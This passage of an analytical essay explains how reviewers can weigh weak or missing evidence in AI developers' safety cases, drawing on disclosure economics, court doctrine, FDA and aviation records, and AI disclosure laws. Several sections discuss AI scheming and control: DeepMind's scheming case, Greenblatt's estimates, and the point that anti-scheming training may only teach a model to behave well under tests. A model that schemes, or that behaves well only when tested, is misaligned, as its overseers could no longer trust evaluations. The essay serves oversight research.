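The experiment can't prove that expectations caused the difference, because Barnett and colleagues measured expectations without trying to change them. People who paid closer attention might have answered differently in both parts, although the researchers screened out inattentive participants. Their model also fit only slightly better than one based on a fixed minimum acceptable strength. On one measure of fit, the scores differed by about 3 points, and each had a standard error of more than 9.

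### When people overdo it

Experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman are a better example of bias. They found that people who read weak evidence for a prediction can think it less likely than people who read no evidence, which Brown University (2011) calls the "weak evidence effect". One question, which appears in the LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Participants who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower answers than those who hadn't. Yet other people who saw the tax credit sentence on its own rated it as evidence for more hybrid and electric cars.

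New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a similar question about the 2010 U.S. House elections. The weak evidence for a Republican victory was the *Denver Post*'s endorsement of one Republican candidate in Colorado. An endorsement in a single district can hardly make a national victory less likely.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak evidence in front of them and are then less likely to consider other facts. Someone who might have thought about petrol prices and better batteries thinks about $250 instead. Participants in all five experiments were asked for quick judgements, so people who take more time may be less prone to the effect. But Fernbach thought it probably influenced long-term decisions as well.

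A commenter on *weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* defended the participants by arguing that people should consider why someone chose to report a particular fact. If the question's author mentions only a $250 credit, perhaps there was nothing better to mention. This may explain part of the result, and Barnett and colleagues accept that the basic effect can arise whether or not people reason about a speaker's motives. But the defence works only if participants thought the author was trying to persuade them, because a neutral experimenter has no reason to pick the best evidence for hybrid cars.

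Reviewers may make the same mistake with the hacking puzzles. A reviewer may be so struck by how little the puzzles prove that they forget their reasons for setting the baseline risk at only 30%, such as the fact that weaker models from the same developer have caused no trouble. Forgetting those reasons raises the estimate even if the reviewer infers nothing from a missing test. The reviewer can guard against this by listing the reasons for the baseline before opening the safety case and rereading them afterwards.

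### Separating a sound inference from a biased one

A weak argument is evidence of danger only if it was close to the best the developer could offer, so the reviewer should ask why the developer wrote the document, who was meant to read it, and whether the developer knew that a decision depended on it. A short summary for the public is a poor guide to a developer's best argument. DeepMind's scheming case is harder to judge because its purpose was unclear. If DeepMind relied on it for deployment, the short paragraph about human oversight may have been the best support DeepMind had. If the case was mainly meant to present new tests, DeepMind may have spent little time on that paragraph. A developer may also withhold a stronger argument, and the reviewer then has to consider why.

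The reviewer also needs to know whether the argument was the main support for a claim or a supplement. Safety cases don't always label arguments this way, but the reviewer can check whether the claim would still have adequate support without the argument. If it would, the argument was a supplement and its weakness is no reason to worry. Otherwise, the developer was relying on it.

A reviewer who scores each argument and takes the average will misjudge supplementary arguments. If a realistic test scores nine out of ten and the puzzles score four, the average is 6.5, and the developer loses marks for providing extra evidence. Harris and colleagues report that people often average like this in laboratory tasks with unfamiliar material, although the students who read James's reference did not. Reviewers could easily use a method with which the psychologist Lola Lopes reduced the habit. She told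 people to decide first whether a piece of evidence was for or against the claim, and only then how far to change their minds.

Most importantly, the reviewer should decide how strong an argument to expect before reading the safety case. For the claim about hacking, the reviewer might write, "If the model is safe, there is a 60% chance that this developer will report a multi-day test on a realistic network." Without such a note, a reviewer who distrusts the developer can easily decide afterwards that anyone with a safe model would have run a realistic test, while a more sympathetic reviewer might decide that puzzles were all anyone could have expected. The two would then draw opposite conclusions from the same puzzles, and neither could check whether they had formed their expectation before their conclusion.

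A written expectation also protects the reviewer from being swayed by whatever they read last. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that a weak safety case will look worse to someone who has just read a powerful attack on it. A higher standard is reasonable if the developer had seen the attack and had time to answer it, but a developer that wrote first couldn't have known what to answer. An excellent safety case from another company should raise the standard only if it shows that a strong argument is more feasible than the reviewer had thought. The reviewer can then change the written expectation, note the reason, and apply the new standard to every developer in a similar position.

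The Stick Contest offers some support for this advice, since participants stated their expectations first and those expectations predicted their later judgements. But everyone followed the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that stating an expectation in advance makes judgements more accurate.

### When a weak argument looks strong

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a long, polished document as a strong argument. A developer with money and good writers can produce hundreds of pages about a dangerous system almost as easily as about a safe one, and language models have made fluent technical prose even easier to produce. If length and polish are about equally common in safety cases for safe and dangerous systems, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Length isn't a bad sign either, since a full safety case may need hundreds of pages.

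Many weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. In the Stick Contest, a contestant who could show all five sticks, each six inches long, would prove that the average was above five inches. Showing the same six-inch stick five times would prove no more than showing it once. In the invented hacking example, five independent results, each as informative as the puzzles, would lower the estimate of danger from 30% to about 5% if taken at face value. Five sets of puzzles that all measured the same narrow skill would leave it near 22%.

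DeepMind's tests of situational awareness, for example, overlap, so the number of tests can mislead a reviewer. To avoid this, a reviewer can write one sentence for each thing the developer observed, merge the sentences that describe the same thing, and compare the remaining sentences with the expectation written down in advance.

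## When the developer may be choosing silence

A developer may leave an argument out because the evidence for it is bad. A developer that has its test results can decide whether to publish them, and it can guess what readers will think if it doesn't. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, mostly among sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

### Why silence can mean the worst

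Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades as an example. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each student may show theirs to an employer or keep it private. If only students with at least a 3.8 show their grades, the others average 2.9. The employer would then assume that a silent student with a 3.5 has a 2.9, so that student would do better to show the 3.5. Once everyone above 2.9 has shown their grades, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the employer should assume that a silent student has a 2.0.

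Economists call this unravelling. It works because the average of everyone below a cut-off is always lower than the cut-off, so anyone just below it gains by disclosing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can hide data or be vague, but he can't lie. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very bad news. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggests the model could also describe a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator.

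The buyer should be just as sceptical of vague statements. If a developer knows exactly how often its model succeeded at a hacking test but writes only that the figure was "under 50%", the buyer should assume it was just under 50%.

Unravelling depends on several conditions that safety cases often don't meet. According to a Duke University lecture (2025), the seller must always have the information, everyone must know that the seller has it, and disclosing it must cost nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that fraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Milgrom's buyer must also notice that something is missing, which is hard for a reviewer who doesn't know which tests the developer ran.

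The developer must also know what its readers want. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses companies that don't know this. A high score on a biology test, for example, might please a drug company looking for a capable model but alarm a regulator. A developer that can't tell which reader matters more may prefer to publish nothing, whatever the score.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

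In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming their business. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and hope investors think he has no information either.

A simple version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system's safety quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the developer has evidence of it with probability *p*. The developer wants the reviewer's estimate of quality to be as high as possible. If it has evidence, it will publish when the quality is above some cut-off *t* and stay silent when it is below. At the cut-off, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so *t* equals the average quality of silent developers' systems:

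t = ((1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2) / ((1 − p) + p × t)

The first part of the numerator represents developers without evidence, whose systems have an average quality of ½. The second represents those hiding evidence, whose systems have an average quality of *t*/2. If *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, the solution is

t = s / (1 + s)

The share of silent developers who are hiding something turns out to be 1 − *s*.

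| Probability that the developer has evidence | Quality to infer from silence | Share of silent developers hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Before hearing anything, the reviewer expects a quality of 0.5. If the developer has an even chance of having evidence, silence lowers this only to 0.41. Even if that chance is 0.9, the reviewer should infer a quality of 0.24, well above zero. Assuming the worst is nearly right only if the reviewer is almost certain that the developer has the evidence.

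A developer seeking permission to release a system may care only whether the reviewer thinks it is safe. Such a developer publishes any evidence it has if the system is safe and hides it if not. If *p* is the probability that the developer has evidence, the probability of silence is 1 for an unsafe system and 1 − *p* for a safe one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *p*). With an invented baseline risk of 30%, silence raises the estimated risk to 32% if *p* is 0.1, 46% if it is 0.5, and 81% if it is 0.9.

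The reviewer therefore needs to estimate *p* for each missing item. It is close to 1 for a cheap, standard test that the developer reported for its last three models. It is much lower for a test that nobody has designed yet, or one the developer lacks the skill to run.

In Dye's model, having evidence is a matter of luck, but AI developers choose which tests to run and may skip one because they expect a bad result. A reviewer should accept "we have not tested this" as an innocent explanation only if the developer would probably have skipped the test for a safe system too.

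### Redactions and the cost of disclosure

Disclosure can also be expensive. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith's lecture explains, a company pays a fixed cost *c* to disclose, perhaps because competitors learn something useful. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, and every company has evidence, then companies below 2*c* stay silent, and a reader should infer a quality of *c* from silence. With a cost of 0.2, for example, companies below 0.4 stay silent and a reader should infer 0.2. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses, so silence is no longer a sign of low quality.

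This model suits redactions, because a developer that blacks out a passage has the information. Smith notes that companies often redact contracts they must file with American financial regulators, and that the cost of disclosure explains this silence better than ignorance does. AI developers have similar reasons to hide their training methods from rivals. They also have security reasons to withhold details, since a detailed account of how a filter catches dangerous requests would help people evade it.

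Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, which is that the cost of disclosure may depend on what there is to disclose. Suppose an AI developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. If the model was useless, the developer can publish the transcripts safely, but if it gave good instructions, publishing them would be dangerous. Redacted transcripts are therefore some evidence that the model is capable. They are much weaker evidence that it is unsafe, because the developer may have protections that stop the public from getting the same help.

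A developer would redact the details of how its filter works whether the filter worked well or badly, so that redaction barely changes the estimate of risk. Hiding how often the filter failed would be harder to justify, since an overall failure rate is much less useful to an attacker than an explanation of each failure. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of redacted results than of redacted methods.

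Redactions can even hide good news. Smith discusses models in which a company's success would attract competitors, so the company keeps quiet about it. A developer that has found a better way to make AI models safe might treat the method as a trade secret, and leaving it out would make the safety case look weaker.

### Readers are often too trusting

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. In each round, one player saw a whole number from one to five and could either show it to another player or stay silent. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess. The first player couldn't lie, so the theory predicts that silence will come to mean "one".

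The players with the secret numbers revealed high ones and hid low ones. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence, and their stated beliefs about the hidden numbers were also too optimistic. The players who hid numbers had, on average, accurate beliefs about how the guessers would respond, so they were taking advantage of the guessers' insufficient scepticism.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. People reviewing AI usually don't get it either, since a reviewer who overlooks a missing test may never learn what it would have shown. But the players knew that the other side had the number and could reveal it for free. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people are too trusting when silence most strongly suggests a bad result, but it doesn't show that they are too trusting of a developer that may not have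 run the test.

### Missing evidence in court

Courts have faced the same problem for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to learn its value. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and returned only the empty setting. When the boy sued, the goldsmith did not produce the jewel. The judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise.

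This is an early example of an adverse inference, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Modern courts generally consider three things:

- whether that party controlled the evidence
- whether one would expect the party to produce it if it were favourable
- whether the party has a good explanation for its absence

These closely match the conditions for unravelling. If the goldsmith still had the stones, he could easily have shown that they were poor, so the judge's assumption was a reasonable estimate. If he had already sold them, he might have been unable to show anything, and the assumption probably exaggerated their value. It was still a fair way to treat someone who had taken the stones, but that fairness is a reason to make him pay, not evidence of what they were worth.

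Courts limit this inference in ways reviewers can use. English courts usually require some other evidence on the point first, so silence can strengthen an existing case but can't establish one by itself. American federal courts may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. Carelessness isn't enough, because a careless company loses favourable records too.

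A reviewer doesn't have to follow the courts' rule about other evidence, which exists partly to protect people from losing a case on silence alone. A reviewer can raise a probability slightly without punishing anyone. Whether the omission was careless or deliberate matters to both courts and reviewers, because the missing evidence is likely to be unfavorable only if someone left it out on purpose.

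### System cards that came late or not at all

AI developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its tests, limits and protections. In 2025, three major releases came without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Google almost certainly had test results by then, so a lack of results is a poor explanation for the delay. But preparing a document takes time, and a company in a hurry might delay the card for a safe model as easily as for a dangerous one. A delay is also weaker evidence of a bad result than a refusal to publish, since a developer gains little from hiding a terrible result for three weeks. When DeepMind later published its scheming tests of the same model, the results mildly supported its claim, so Google does not seem to have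 been hiding anything alarming about scheming.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said there would be no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. If OpenAI applied this rule to every model of that kind, the absence of a card would be almost no evidence about GPT-4.1 in particular. A reviewer can check whether the company published cards for similar models. The explanation would be less convincing if OpenAI had adopted the rule just before this release.

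xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it came without a model card even though xAI had committed to share evaluation results. xAI did publish a card in August. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an adverse inference, because xAI controlled the results and had given readers reason to expect them.

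An early draft of xAI's safety framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities that the final version dropped. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's limits. This direct evidence about Grok 4 should worry a reviewer more than the missing card does, although a model can exceed a capability limit and still be safe if its protections are good enough.

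xAI's silence is less informative because its framework scored only 5% in the same study for how it planned to reduce risks. A company that documents so little might well have released a safe model without a card. But the low score is also a reason to doubt that xAI's protections were good, so it raises the baseline estimate of risk even as it weakens the evidence from silence.

### Risks that a report leaves out

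A missing chapter is harder to notice than a missing document. Anthropic's first risk report under its 2026 policy was 104 pages long and had main chapters on sabotage by AI models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but no separate chapter on cyberattacks. A reader could miss this, or notice it and not know whether Anthropic thought the risk was low, had covered it in another document, or preferred not to discuss it.

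One proposal is to add a section called "Risks Not Considered" to future reports. The developer would list the risks it left out, including any that other leading developers cover, and give its reason for each. A sentence or two would often be enough.

A section giving the reason for each omission would make omissions more informative because it would take very little effort to write. Every developer knows why it left a chapter out, so failing to give a reason for omitting a well-known risk would be hard to explain innocently. The section would also help meet Milgrom's condition that the reader can tell when something is missing. Its main weakness is that developers would choose their own reasons, and could use a vague phrase such as "outside the scope of this report" that explains nothing.

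Developers rarely give such reasons in their current safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 frameworks and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded certain risks. OpenAI and Meta list criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible and severe, but don't explain why the excluded risks don't meet them. Since nearly every company omits these explanations, a reviewer can't conclude much when one company omits them.

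A stated reason for excluding a risk can also be more informative than silence. Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves. Its stated reason is that studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause real harm use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen. This makes the risks uncertain but doesn't show that they are small, so a reviewer should keep the baseline estimate for each.

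### What the law requires

All three releases without cards came before the main disclosure laws took effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer avoid the requirement just by saying its model isn't a frontier one.

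SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An unexplained redaction is therefore more suspicious than it was before the law.

In the European Union, developers can comply with their duties under the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Those who sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, including why they consider its risks acceptable. Much of this material can remain confidential. Finding no safety argument on a developer's website is therefore less informative than finding none in the documents it gave the AI Office.

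New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California's SB 53 inspired both this act and a similar framework in Illinois. They describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. They say California still has to settle how much detail a framework must contain, so a thin framework may be legal.

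Silence is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe when the law requires disclosure, because developers with safe systems then have another reason to disclose. To use invented figures, suppose 30% of systems are unsafe and, without a legal duty, 60% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones have no system card. A missing card then raises the estimated risk from 30% to 36%. If a duty reduces those shares to 5% and 20%, a missing card raises the estimate to 63%.

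The same duty makes a published card less reassuring. In this example, a card lowers the estimate to 18% without the duty but only to 27% with it, because most developers of unsafe systems now publish one too. Reviewers will have to rely more on what the card contains.

The duty's effect also depends on whether developers obey it. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A large developer could easily afford that to hide a result that would delay an important release. The fine alone would therefore not make silence rare, though a developer might still comply to protect its reputation.

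When the law requires companies to report bad news, silence can be a good sign. In *No news is good news*, Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas (2016) model companies that risk lawsuits if they hide bad news. Investors punish silence when they expect a company to disclose good news, and reward it when they expect the company to disclose bad news. If companies must report serious incidents, a regulator that receives no reports should therefore become slightly less worried. But a company may also be silent because it failed to notice an incident, so the regulator should be less reassured if the company's monitoring is poor.

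### Why a zero is not an estimate of danger

Organisations that rate AI developers often give no credit for anything a developer hasn't published. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These figures rate only the companies' frameworks, not how safe their models are. The raters did not count model cards, research papers or anything the companies did in private. They mention Anthropic's 2022 research describing open-ended attempts to make its models misbehave. If the framework doesn't include this practice, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. The raters accept that a company with good practices and few documents could score below one with worse practices and clearer documents.

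A developer's score can depend heavily on what the raters count. In this study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both ratings could be accurate, because they measure different things.

Scoring silence as zero is still sensible. It treats every company alike, spares the raters from guessing what happens in private, and removes any advantage in hiding a bad practice. The raters behave like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, and companies that want a better score have to publish more. Stelling and colleagues defend their approach similarly, arguing that companies should document these practices publicly so that others can hold them to account.

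A reviewer who wants to estimate danger has to ask how likely the developer was to have the evidence, and how likely it was to publish that evidence if it was good. In the example based on Dye's model, a developer with an even chance of having evidence would get a zero for silence, although the best estimate of its system's quality is 0.41. The zero would be close to the best estimate only if the developer almost certainly had the evidence and could publish it freely.

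The scores can help with the second part of that question, because they show what companies normally leave out. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, in which independent staff check the work of the people managing a risk. If another company's framework doesn't mention internal audit, the omission is a real weakness but not an unusual one.

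## How often safe systems have weak safety cases

A gap in a safety case is strong evidence of danger only if it is rare among safe systems. To measure how rare it is, a researcher would need a large group of systems known to be safe, their safety cases, and reviewers who agree on what counts as a gap. Nobody has all of these for AI. Developers have published few safety cases, and it is too early to say which of their models were safe. Other fields have better records, but each lacks something needed for this measurement.

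### Faults in three real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three industrial safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their complaints were real fallacies.

| Subject of the safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total, without duplicates |
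|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across all European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The first safety case gave four reasons for its claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three reasons were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The third safety case argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when an aircraft crosses from one region to another.

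Greenwell and colleagues found eight public safety cases and chose three that non-experts could follow. All three contained fallacies, which suggests that finding one or two is almost no evidence that a system is dangerous. But the study did not assess whether the systems were safe, so it can't show how often safe systems have flawed safety cases. The sample was also small, and nearly all the fallacies were in the two safety cases that were preliminary.

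The totals also depend heavily on who was counting. In the first safety case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of a single bad inference. Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest, while reviewer B marked every one. If we count that inference once, the total falls to 15. Apart from fallacies of that type, the two reviewers marked no passage in common. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the way of reviewing as well as the kind of gap. To tell whether a safety case has unusually many faults, a reviewer has to compare it with others that the same people have read under the same rules.

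### An aircraft that caught fire

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, recounts that a safety case from 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe. The original manufacturers wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the Nimrod. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.

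Unresolved risks are probably a less reliable warning of disaster than this suggests. Haddon-Cave also lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, such as excessive length and authors who may never have seen the equipment. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Many aircraft and trains that never crashed probably had safety cases with the same faults.

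Accident inquiries look only at systems that failed, so they can give some idea of how often unsafe systems have gaps in their safety cases, but not of how often safe ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety cases of 95% of unsafe aircraft and 85% of safe ones left some risks unresolved. Almost every crash inquiry would find such risks, but they would be only weak evidence that an aircraft was unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Investigators also know which risk led to the crash, but before the crash it was one of many on a list.

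A reviewer in 2005 could still have learned a lot from the risk itself. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s, and some of their hottest pipes ran through a bay with no fire suppression. These facts about the aircraft would have been alarming even if every other entry on the list had been complete. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that their authors would stop assuming safety from the start.

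### Drugs that regulators refused at first

Drug approvals provide better data because regulators record successes as well as failures. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. By mid-2013 it had also approved 71 of the 151 it initially refused, after a median delay of 435 days.

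If we treat eventual approval as a sign that a drug was good enough all along, 71 of the 222 good drugs, or 32%, were refused at first. So, by definition, were all 80 of the drugs that never won approval. A first refusal then has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and raises the probability that a drug will never win approval from 26% to 53%. That is a large rise, but nearly half of the drugs refused at first were good by this measure.

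The reason for a refusal made a big difference. The study's totals and percentages give the following breakdown:

| Deficiency in the first application | Drugs refused | Approved later | Share approved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Safety and effectiveness | 41 | 13 | 32% |

Among all 302 drugs, the FDA found a safety deficiency serious enough to help block approval in 17% of those it eventually approved and 54% of those it never approved, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2. This ratio applies to a reviewer who has just found such a deficiency. Among only the drugs the FDA refused, safety problems were about equally common in those that later won approval (52%) and those that never did (54%), so a reviewer who already knows that a drug was refused learns almost nothing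 about its prospects from hearing that safety was among the reasons.

Sacks and colleagues counted a drug as having a safety deficiency if there was evidence that it was harmful or too little evidence to judge. Direct evidence of harm predicted whether a refused drug would later be approved much better than safety deficiencies in general did. In trials of 11 of the refused drugs, more patients died on the new drug than on the treatment it was compared with, and the FDA later approved none of the 11. If each had had the average 47% chance of later approval, the probability that none would be approved would have been about one in a thousand.

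Eventual approval is an imperfect measure of safety. The FDA accepts some risk when the benefits are large enough, and companies often dealt with safety concerns by changing the label or adding a plan to manage the risk. By the end of the study, companies had not resubmitted 64 of the 80 unapproved drugs for the same use, and some of these may have been good drugs that were too expensive to test again. The FDA both found the deficiencies and made the final decisions, so the two are not independent. Still, only one of the approved drugs had left the market for safety reasons, which suggests that the FDA rarely approved a very dangerous drug.

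The agency approved 72% of cancer drugs at the first attempt but only 31% of drugs for lung disease and allergies. If false-alarm rates vary this much between branches of medicine, a reviewer should be very cautious about applying any of them to AI.

Innocent gaps are probably more common in AI, because drug companies have clearer instructions. The FDA can refuse to review an application that is too incomplete, though it rarely does. According to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, missing scientific or technical material accounted for 84.5% of the FDA's reasons for refusing. About a quarter of the letters noted that the company had ignored the FDA's earlier advice, so those companies can't say they didn't know what the regulator wanted. AI developers often have that excuse because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, frontier AI lacks the established standards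 from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

A reviewer also has to check how a collection of failures became public. In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 refusal letters into a single database, but RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* notes that all of them concerned products it later approved. A false-alarm rate estimated from those letters would be 100%. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a study of EU drug applications, has the opposite limitation. It covers only applications that failed or that companies withdrew, and it acknowledges that it can't compare them with all applications from the same period. The FDA has since also released letters for rejected drugs and promised to publish new ones promptly, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. These releases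 should make later estimates more reliable.

### Why the rate may be very high for advanced AI

The available estimates for the most capable AI systems come from argument rather than records. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies would probably fail to write "high-assurance safety cases", which would show that a company's AI has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of success below 20% if, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

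One of his reasons is that a developer could have good evidence of safety and still be unable to write the safety case. An expert who spent a long time with all the evidence might be convinced that the system is safe, but a safety case also has to be thorough, free of important errors and clear enough for others to audit, which takes a lot more work.

He also thinks developers may not be able to tell whether they are in a safe situation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that scheming isn't a problem. If the evidence looks much the same whether or not a model is scheming, developers could still almost never demonstrate safety, so the false-alarm rate would be close to 100%.

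Greenblatt's estimates show how far the evidence might fall short. He thought that even very favourable evidence on scheming, which he considered only about 15% likely, would leave the probability of scheming at around 3%. By his arithmetic, a developer would need further evidence favouring safety by 13 to 1 to lower that to 0.25%, though the correct figure is a little over 12 to 1. This could be evidence that the model isn't scheming, or that the developer's protections would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it were.

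He gave a 40% chance that a company couldn't reduce the risk tenfold through control and stay competitive. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.31%, just above his limit. He gave a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction, which would leave a risk of about 0.8%, would be infeasible. The company would also have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, which he considered very difficult.

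These numbers are one person's judgement, and he says the answer is sensitive to the starting estimate. He thought other respected experts might be two to four times more optimistic but still wouldn't expect to rule out scheming. Yet someone four times more optimistic would start from about 0.75% and need only 3 to 1, which is within the range he thought control would probably provide. So the argument supports a high false-alarm rate more firmly than it supports any particular figure.

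### Whether better methods have lowered it

People who are more hopeful reply that the difficulty reflects a current lack of skill. They think the purpose of alignment research is to learn how to make such arguments, and that a safety case for a model like GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 should be fairly easy because those models can't do much harm. Safety cases would also be easier to make if they only had to establish a looser bound on risk. One participant in this debate thought developers could probably get the estimated risk down to 1–5% for powerful models whose inner workings nobody understands, using control, monitoring and experiments on how misalignment arises.

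Developers might also use AI to do more of the safety research. Greenblatt calculated, on fairly optimistic assumptions, that this could add the equivalent of six years of work before AI surpassed top experts. But five of those years would come from AI so capable that it would need its own safety case.

Greenblatt argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to safety cases written at the end to justify a decision. This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases are useless, but it does not show that developers can find the extra 13 to 1.

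In research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That looks close to the reduction Greenblatt wanted, but it was measured in tests. The same training might teach a model that hides its aims well to behave better during tests, so a tenfold fall in bad behaviour could be much weaker than 10-to-1 evidence that the model isn't scheming.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has given developers more guidance on what a safety case should look like. DeepMind published its scheming case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* described its faults in enough detail for others to avoid them. Feakins and colleagues wrote a sample argument about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the sample sets out the controls during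 development, at deployment and afterwards.

As a result, developers in late 2026 have less excuse than those in 2024 for attaching evidence to a claim without arguing how it supports the claim. The false-alarm rate for that gap, meaning how often safe systems have it, should be falling. The rate for failure to prove that a powerful model has no hidden aims has probably changed much less. Reviewers should therefore date any estimate of a false-alarm rate and revise it when someone publishes a method others can copy.

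### Shared and unusual gaps

Without knowing which systems are safe, a reviewer can still count how many developers have a particular gap. This sets a limit on how much the gap can matter:

risk after a gap ≤ baseline risk / share of all systems with the gap

The limit follows from Bayes' rule, because at most all of the unsafe systems can have the gap. With an invented baseline risk of 20%, it gives:

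| Share of systems with the gap | Highest possible risk after finding it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | No limit below 100% |

A gap that every developer has doesn't show how one developer's system compares with the others. If Greenblatt is right that at most 20% of companies would manage a high-assurance safety case, then any one company's failure to do so could raise a 20% baseline probability that its system is unsafe to at most 25%. This applies his forecast loosely, because it concerns a company's whole series of models rather than a single system.

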